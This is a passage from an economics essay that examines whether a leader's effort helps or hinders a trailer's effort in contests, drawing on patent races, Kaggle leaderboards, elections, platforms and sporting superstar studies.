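Their patent equation allows a rough test of the elasticity condition, though neither paper includes one. The equation multiplies a power of the firm's own research by a power of its technological neighbours' research, so it has the same form as A(x)y raised to a power. In the larger sample, the powers are 0.170 for the firm's own research and 0.284 for its neighbours' combined research. If firms' chances of winning a race were proportional to their patents, η would be 0.284 times the leader's share of the neighbours' research, divided by 0.170. It would exceed one only if the leader accounted for more than about 60%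 of the neighbours' research. The average firm's accumulated research is about 1% of the average total for neighbours.

The 2013 estimates put the threshold share at about 25%, still far above 1%. The threshold falls to about 6% if productivity is used instead of patents, because a firm's own research has a very small measured effect on its productivity. A few giant companies might exceed 6%. But productivity is measured by sales, which are less closely tied to winning a patent race than patents are. The calculation also assumes the effect is the same for every firm and field, although a race in a narrow field could have one dominant source of knowledge.

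Bloom and colleagues also looked at how firms' research budgets respond to each other, which is the response of effort. Firms spent more when rivals in the same market spent more. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once they used changes in research tax credits to isolate the effect of rivals' spending, so firms may have been reacting to the same opportunities. Lucking and colleagues found a positive response that survived this test only weakly. Their coefficients imply that if rivals spend 10% more, a firm's research rises by about 0.5% relative to its sales, and that it rises by about 1.2% if technological neighbours do. (The paper prints 5.4% and 12.5%, which is ten times too much.)

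### Why a trailer may speed up in a suppressive race

A positive response would not show empowerment even if it were certain. In many models of races, including Kim and Poggi's, firms pay for as long as the race lasts, whereas a player in the raffle pays once. Suppose two firms succeed at rates h and m, so that the first wins with probability h/(h + m), which is the lottery rule. The prize is worth 10 and the first firm pays h² a year until someone wins. Its expected payoff is

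(10h − h²) / (h + m),

and its best response to m is √(m² + 10m) − m. It chooses 3.48 against a rival at 4, and 3.66 if the rival goes up to 5. The firm is behind in both cases and does more when the leader does more, although the success function is suppressive. A faster rival ends the race sooner, so the firm pays for its higher rate over a shorter time. Here efforts are complements for both firms at once.

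The best-known study of an actual race, Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants, probably because rivals matter less to each other in those cases. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists two more papers, Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), with evidence that firms that are behind try to catch up.

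Lerner relates the result to Jennifer Reinganum's theory that an established firm has less to gain from an innovation, because it would partly replace profits the firm already earns. In that theory, the firms differ in what they stand to win. A trailer may also innovate more because it can copy the leader's last drive, or because a product that starts further back is easier to improve. Lerner's study shows how innovation varies with a firm's position, but not whether the leader's effort makes the trailer's effort more or less effective.

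### Contests with a public leaderboard

Online contests leave a far more detailed record than patent races do. On Kaggle, where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, a public leaderboard shows each contestant's best score so far but not the method behind it.

Wooten (2022), in *Leaps in innovation and the Bannister effect in contests*, used 25,898 Kaggle attempts to study what happens after someone makes a sudden large improvement. The title refers to Roger Bannister, who ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954 and was soon followed by others. Wooten argues that rivals learn from a high score that a much better solution exists, which can lead them to breakthroughs of their own.

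This study comes closest of any in this section to the mechanism behind empowerment, because it concerns what a rival's next attempt can achieve. But trailers can score better without being more likely to win, because a leap also raises the score they have to beat. If that alone cuts the probability that a trailer's next submission takes first place from 10% to 4%, the clue from the leap has to make a score at the new level 2.5 times as likely just to restore the 10%.

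Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, ask how a leaderboard changes players' behaviour. They note that theory gives no clear answer, because some players may give up when they see how far behind they are while others keep working to stay competitive. They estimate a model of how players decide whether to continue and use it to compare contests with and without a leaderboard. In an earlier version with 55 Kaggle contests, Lemus and Marshall (2018) found that outcomes depended more on what players could see than on how the organiser divided the prizes or restricted entry.

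This evidence is about how effort responds, and its bearing on the cross-effect depends on what the model assumes about learning. If the model rules out a visible score changing what the next submission achieves, a leader's advance can only make the trailer's task harder in the model, and the estimates will not capture the clue that Wooten describes.

When players don't know whether a goal is attainable, news of a rival's success can also encourage the trailer by showing that it is. *Designing Dynamic Contests* separates this encouragement effect from the discouragement of knowing that someone else is ahead. If the players had known from the start that the goal was attainable, the same news would only have discouraged them.

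Copying is much more direct when contestants can see each other's work. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, by Miu, Gulley and colleagues, covers 14 years of such contests. Most progress came from small changes to the best current entry, and successful small changes outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1. This shows that the leader's work spread widely and that trailers improved by using it. As with the randomised contest with open code, it doesn't settle the sign of the cross-effect.

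Records like these could give a better estimate of the cross-effect than patent data. An economist could compare how often submissions made shortly before and shortly after a leader's advance led to a final win for the contestants who made them. The comparison would have to account for who keeps submitting, because if the weakest contestants quit first, the remaining submissions would look more effective. It would also need advances whose timing was unrelated to the state of the contest, such as a leader's submission that appeared late on the leaderboard because of a technical fault.

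## Politics, platforms and sport

Sorokin and Matros's other main example is an election, and their appendix adds rival platforms, competition for staff and several sports. They do not claim to establish that any particular mechanism is at work. Most of the examples describe a real way a lead affects the trailer. But a lead can also change the trailer's costs, potential winnings or strength next year, and none of these effects is suppression or empowerment.

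### Donors and the press

When one candidate for office outspends another, some donors, brokers and media owners support the candidate who looks ahead because they want contracts or friendly regulation from the winner. More spending by the front-runner strengthens their support, so the trailing candidate's next advertisement achieves less, which is suppression. Media outlets that depend on their audience gain more from scrutiny and contrast when there is a clear front-runner, so the challenger's message reaches more people, which Sorokin and Matros class as empowerment.

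The raffle can represent the favour-seekers if we assume they make each unit of a candidate's spending count in proportion to that candidate's total, so that doubling the total makes it count four times as much. If the front-runner then raises spending from 3 units to 4 while the trailer spends 1, the trailer's marginal effectiveness falls by 38%, from 0.180 to 0.111. Without the favour-seekers, it falls by 15%.

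The effect of scrutiny depends on what the coverage does for the trailer. Suppose the front-runner's fourth unit of spending prompts reporters to give the trailer free publicity worth one unit. The trailer's chance of winning rises from 0.25 to 0.33, but their marginal effectiveness falls from 0.188 to 0.111, because the free publicity replaces some of what they would have bought. Scrutiny empowers the trailer only if the coverage amplifies their own campaign, for example by repeating their attacks to a larger audience. Under the lottery rule, the amplification must also pass the elasticity test from the patent race.

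Sorokin and Matros cite three works on politics that might supply evidence, but two of them mainly develop theory. David Strömberg's *Mass Media Competition, Political Competition, and Public Policy* (2004) models how news outlets choose what to cover, and finds that they favour large groups and groups that advertisers want to reach. Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) models a government that can pay outlets to suppress bad news. Each outlet can refuse and be the only one to publish, so silencing many independent outlets costs more than silencing a few. These models explain why news outlets might side with the powerful or expose them, but neither estimates how one candidate's spending changes the effect of another's.

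The third, *Money and Politics* (2022) by Avis, Ferraz, Finan and Varjão, does measure the effect of a change in campaign spending, using a reform that limited spending in Brazilian mayoral elections. Stricter limits brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made sitting mayors less likely to win re-election. These results do not identify the cross-effect, because limiting the front-runner's spending helps the challenger whether the cross-effect is positive or negative.

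The table shows this in the cubic model with b = c = 1. A limit cuts the front-runner's effort from 0.4 to 0.3, and the trailer, whose unit cost is 0.7, chooses its best response.

| Contest | Trailer's effort | Trailer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressive, a = 0.5 | 0.138 → 0.150 | 0.371 → 0.414 |
| Neutral, a = 0 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.388 → 0.418 |
| Empowering, a = −0.5 | 0.158 → 0.150 | 0.401 → 0.421 |

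The trailer's chance rises in every row, but the trailer's own spending rises only under suppression. A spending limit could therefore reveal the sign of the cross-effect if it constrained the front-runner but not the trailer. An economist would have to follow challengers who spent less than the limit both before and after the reform. Even then, new candidates would change the contest, and donors who could no longer give to the front-runner might give to the challenger, which would raise the challenger's spending whatever the sign.

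### Lock-in and open standards

On a platform with a proprietary interface, a larger user base attracts more users, because people want to be where others already are. According to Sorokin and Matros, this lock-in makes a trailing platform's spending less effective. They class interoperability as empowering because open standards let the trailer build on the leader's tools and infrastructure.

A small model, which is not in their paper, supports the first claim but only part of the second. Let P be the chance that a user picks the first platform, x and y the two platforms' investment, and m the weight that users put on company. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P), equals

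(x − y) + m(2P − 1).

The second term is the leader's advantage from having more users. If m is 1, a platform's marginal effectiveness is 0.50 when the two platforms are level. It falls to 0.16 when the leader is 1.1 units ahead, because the leader has already won 86% of users.

Full compatibility lets users of either platform reach everyone, so m falls to zero and the corresponding figures become 0.25 and 0.19. Suppression is much weaker, but the trailer's investment still becomes less effective as the leader invests more. Compatibility also halves the effect of investment at a tie, so a regulator who saw both firms invest less after a compatibility rule could not infer that the rule was empowering.

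Access to the leader's tools might still reverse the sign if those tools make the trailer's own work more productive and keep improving as the leader invests. If access only spares the trailer from building its own version, it just lowers the trailer's cost. Sorokin and Matros describe disputes over dominant digital platforms as disagreements about whether a is positive or negative in a given market, but they give no estimates. Many of those disputes may instead be about how strong the suppression is.

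The example of rival space companies raises the same problem of units. If investors back whoever reaches a milestone first, the trailing company finds it harder to raise money. If they think the leader has shown that the technology works, a cheaper challenger may find it easier. Either effect changes the effectiveness of the trailing company's effort if effort means time spent courting investors, but changes the cost of financing that effort if it means engineering.

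### Who trains the staff

In football, small clubs find and develop young players whom big clubs then buy. Sorokin and Matros treat this as suppression. In their opposite example, smaller firms poach people trained by a dominant technology firm, which they treat as empowerment.

Suppose that a club's strength is the number of good players it ends up with, and that its chance of winning is its share of the two clubs' total. The big club puts in 3 units of effort and the small club 1. If the big club takes a tenth of the small club's players for each unit of its own effort, the small club's marginal effectiveness is 0.131. It falls to 0.096 when the big club raises its effort to 4. This 27% drop is nearly twice the 15% drop in the ordinary raffle, without poaching.

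A small club that sells its best player may lose its chance of the title, yet make more money from the transfer fee than the title would have brought. Its youth training then becomes less effective at winning but no less worthwhile, so the club might spend more on training as the big club spends more, even in a strongly suppressive league.

Now let staff move the other way. The big firm trains x people and the small one y, and each unit of the small firm's recruiting also takes a fraction λ of the big firm's people. The small firm's chance of winning is

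(y + λxy) / (x + y),

and its marginal effectiveness is x(1 + λx) / (x + y)². With λ = 0.1, the small firm's marginal effectiveness is 0.244 when the big firm trains 3 people and 0.224 when it trains 4. Poaching makes the small firm's recruiting more effective than the 0.188 and 0.160 it would achieve otherwise. But it still becomes less effective as the big firm trains more, so the contest is suppressive.

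Working out the derivative shows that the sign reverses exactly when the small firm ends up with more than half the staff. With λ = 0.5, the small firm's marginal effectiveness rises from 0.469 to 0.480 as the big firm raises its effort from 3 to 4. The big firm's own chance of winning also rises, from 37.5% to 40%, so it has a reason to continue, unlike the leader in the lottery version of the patent race. But the firm that trains more people is now the underdog, which is hard to reconcile with the dominant technology firm in the example.

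### Slipstreams and overtaking aids

In a bicycle race, most of a rider's power at racing speed goes into pushing air aside, and a rider close behind another avoids much of that work. In wind-tunnel tests and computer simulations published in 2018, Bert Blocken and colleagues found that riders deep inside a large peloton face only 5% to 10% of the air resistance that a lone rider does. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed, so if shelter removes a fixed share of it, a follower saves 42% more power at 45 km/h than at 40 km/h. A leader who speeds up therefore increases the follower's saving, as long as the follower stays close.

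The benefit of shelter counts as a lower cost or as higher effectiveness depending, as before, on the unit of effort, but it lasts only while the gap is small. A leader who accelerates and opens a gap removes the shelter, so each unit of the chaser's energy achieves less. The same race can therefore be empowering at a gap of one metre and suppressive at larger gaps, and a single value of a cannot represent both.

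Open-water swimmers also save energy by drafting, or following one another. Reichel (2025), in *Strategic Effort and Bandwagon Effects in Finite Multi-Stage Games with Non-Linear Externalities*, studies drafting bans that Austrian triathlons introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic. The bans allow a rare comparison of the same sport with and without drafting, which can show how much faster a swimmer goes by following someone. Finding the cross-effect would also require knowing whether extra effort by the follower raised their chance of beating the leader by more when the leader swam faster.

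Formula 1's rules provide such help. Until 2025, a driver less than a second behind another car could open a flap in the rear wing on certain straights to reduce drag. The 2026 rules let every driver adjust the wings on straights, whatever the gap, and replaced the old aid with extra electrical power for a driver within a second of the car ahead. The extra power makes the chaser's attempt to pass more effective, but the chaser loses it if the leader extends the gap from 0.9 seconds to 1.1, so near the one-second threshold the leader's effort makes the chaser's less effective.

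Some forces in racing also work against the follower. Turbulent air behind a car reduces the next car's grip in corners, and a leading driver can take a defensive line that blocks the obvious place to pass. Blocking fits the definition of suppression well because the leader's effort directly reduces what the chaser's next attempt can achieve.

### Drafts and relegation

North American leagues use a reverse-order draft, which lets weak teams choose early among the next year's new players. Sorokin and Matros call this "empowerment by construction" because a current lead raises the trailing side's future strength. Under promotion and relegation, the worst clubs in a division swap places with the best clubs in the division below. Sorokin and Matros class this system as suppression because a club that falls behind loses more and strong clubs build on their advantages.

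Both rules work mainly between seasons. An early draft pick doesn't make another hour of training more effective for a weak team this season. The pick also depends on where the weak team finishes, and a larger winning margin for the champion doesn't improve the pick.

The rules do immediately change the difference between winning and losing, even when the success function stays the same. In the raffle for the hamper, if Ben gets a consolation prize worth £4 for losing, he plays for £12 instead of £16, and, as before, both players buy fewer tickets. This is why a draft can tempt a weak team to stop trying. If losing instead costs him £8, as relegation might, Ben plays for £24 and buys 1.78 tickets instead of 1, and Ann buys 3.56 instead of 3. The rule that penalises the loser, which Sorokin and Matros call suppressive, therefore makes the trailer work harder, while the one that compensates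 the loser, which they call empowering, makes the trailer work less.

A model of many seasons could treat next year's strength as part of the contest. It would need an assumption about how much teams care about the future, and it would no longer be the static contest in which suppression and empowerment are defined.

### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Sport also supplies most of the field evidence on how people respond to a much stronger rival. The studies compare performance between events that a superstar entered and events that the superstar missed. The comparison changes who the rival is, not just how hard the rival tries. Most events also have many entrants and several prizes. In a large lottery contest, nearly everyone's best response to more effort from rivals is to try less, so a negative response would be no surprise.

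*Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) found that professional golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round when Tiger Woods played, and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing. Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play caused the worse scores.

Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2006. On average, before any adjustment, top-ranked golfers scored 6 strokes worse in tournaments with Woods. Much of that gap may reflect the courses, since superstars may choose to enter harder tournaments. Like Brown, they therefore compared each golfer's score with that golfer's average on the same course. The table shows the extra strokes that top-ranked golfers took when Woods played, with standard errors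 in brackets.

| Estimate | First round | Whole tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's original | 0.60 (0.28) | 1.36 (0.73) |
| More tournaments, allowing for golfers' good and bad seasons | 0.68 (0.26) | 1.09 (0.66) |
| More tournaments, also allowing for conditions that all players share | 0.68 (0.35) | 1.09 (1.03) |

The last row matters because everyone in a tournament plays to the same hole positions on the same grass. A difficult week raises all their scores together, so the 38,735 first-round scores in the larger sample contain much less independent information than their number suggests. Connolly and Rendleman had made the same criticism in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars* (2014) and concluded that an adjusted design gives no evidence of a superstar effect.

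The re-analysis weakens Brown's result but does not show that it is wrong. An estimate of 1.09 with a standard error of 1.03 is compatible with anything from one stroke better to three strokes worse, and the first-round estimate is still nearly twice its standard error. Babington and colleagues also lacked the television ratings that Brown used. They describe a study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, which used the tour's partly random pairings and found that golfers who played alongside Woods did no worse.

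Even a firm negative result could have come from golfers who were trying harder to win. Suppose a golfer expects to finish 5 strokes behind the star, and that with safe play the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 strokes. The golfer wins about 5% of the time. A riskier style that adds one stroke on average but doubles the standard deviation raises the chance to 16%. The golfer's average score worsens by about as much as Brown's estimate, even though the riskier style is the better way to win. Reading the scores as evidence about effort therefore requires Brown's check on risky play.

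### Women's golf and alpine skiing

Babington and colleagues looked at three more superstars. When Annika Sörenstam played in women's golf tournaments between 2000 and 2006, her top-ranked rivals scored 0.6 strokes better over the event, with a standard error of 0.9. The skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn had no clear effect on the times of their highly ranked rivals either. The researchers chose sports in which athletes perform one at a time, so that rivals could not respond to someone beside them.

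A skier who takes a faster, more dangerous line will sometimes crash or miss a gate and record no time. In the men's downhill, skiers outside the top group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish when Maier raced. Their times were about two seconds slower, though that estimate is very imprecise. The pattern suggests that they skied more cautiously rather than taking more risks to catch the leader.

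Downhill racers also have practice runs during the week, so weaker skiers can study the best skiers' lines. The super-G and giant slalom allow no practice on the course, which Babington and colleagues suggest may explain why Maier's presence affected fewer skiers in those events. If a weaker skier copies a better line, the leader has helped them achieve more on their next run. Unlike a general improvement in morale, this could be a source of empowerment, but we cannot tell from finishing rates whether it improved anyone's chance of beating Maier.

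### Chess champions and their rivals

Chess lets researchers separate the effect of playing a star from the effect of being in the same tournament. Bilen and Matros (2023), in *The Queen's Gambit*, analysed more than two million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019. A chess program compared each move with the best one available and measured the loss in hundredths of a pawn. To compare games of similar difficulty, they also trained a neural network on 25,000 other games to predict how large an error a strong human would make in each position.

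The table gives the change in the average error per move. The last column covers only the top-rated quarter of the other players, in games against opponents other than the star.

| Star | Playing against the star | Top rivals, playing others with the star present |
|---|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen, 2013–2019 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Garry Kasparov, 1995–2001 | +2.7 | −1.8 |
| Anatoly Karpov, 1976–1983 | +3.0 | −1.7 |
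| Bobby Fischer, 1962–1970 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Hou Yifan, 2014–2019 | +4.5 | +5.2 |

Players made larger errors against every star. Across all the stars, they were 18 percentage points more likely to lose than in their other games, even in positions of similar difficulty. But playing in the same tournament as a star had no clear effect on average. Bilen and Matros conclude that a star who is only somewhat better inspires the other players, while a far better one makes them choke. The figures for Hou Yifan, the clearest case of a far better star, come from only four tournaments with her and six without.

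The errors players make against a star don't measure the return to effort, so they don't by themselves show suppression. A stronger opponent finds better replies, and a player facing harder problems makes more mistakes at the same level of concentration. The neural network corrects for how difficult a typical master would find each position, but it cannot fully capture the pressure that a particular champion creates over a whole game.

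Bilen and Matros interpret the errors with a model that assumes the lottery rule, and therefore suppression. The model also lets the star's ability raise the rival's cost of effort, an effect they call choking. The rival's poor play could therefore come from a higher cost of effort instead of less effective effort.

They also suppose that an underdog may play for a larger prize, partly because beating a stronger player earns more rating points. But the underdog also loses fewer points by losing. A player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and the expected result, where K is a fixed number, so the difference between a win and a loss is K points for both players.

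The games between the other players are even weaker evidence about the cross-effect, because the star is not in them. Hou Yifan's effort cannot change how much a good move helps one of her rivals to beat another, but it can change what the game is worth. If she is almost certain to win the tournament, her closest rivals are playing for second place, whereas they can still hope for first prize if she sometimes fails. The last column of the table may therefore reflect changes in the prize at stake as much as inspiration or nerves.

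### Sprinters and swimmers

The positive results come from sports in which rivals race side by side. Hill (2014), in *The Superstar Effect in 100-Meter Tournaments*, studied major athletics meetings from 2007 to 2012. Average runners ran faster and were more likely to set a personal best when Usain Bolt took part. The effect was smaller for relatively fast runners, who had the best chance of beating him, and it shrank as a tournament went on.

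Empowerment predicts that a trailer works harder because the leader does more, but other explanations fit Hill's pattern at least as well. In the early rounds runners try to qualify, not to win, and Bolt takes one of the qualifying places, so a runner who might have eased up near the line has to keep going. A fast rival can also help a runner judge the pace. And if athletes plan their season to peak at the meetings Bolt enters, they would run faster there whether or not he ran.

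Swimming shows the response more clearly because officials assign the lanes. *Peer effects of swimmers* (2012) uses records from the Japanese Swimming Federation and reports that people swim faster next to fast rivals. The published version, *Peer Effects among Swimmers* (Yamane and Hayashi, 2015), finds that swimmers respond in particular to the person in the slower adjacent lane, and suggests that being chased improves performance. Bilen and Matros note that the effect appears in freestyle but not in backstroke, where swimmers can barely see the next lane. Waves from the neighbouring swimmer are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

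This is mainly evidence about the swimmer in front, although reviews list it as a positive superstar effect. Under suppression, a leader has a reason to speed up when the chaser does, and under empowerment, a reason to ease off. So if the swimmers are responding to the chance of losing, the result suggests suppression. But they may simply swim faster whenever they notice someone close.

Yamane and Hayashi (2018), in *The Superior Peer Improves Me*, also compared members of swimming teams before and after a newcomer arrived, and found that a stronger newcomer improved the others' performance. Teammates may share a coach, training sessions and technique for months. This looks more like the spread of knowledge in a research race than a response to a rival in the next lane, and it could raise a swimmer's ability without changing their effort in any one race.
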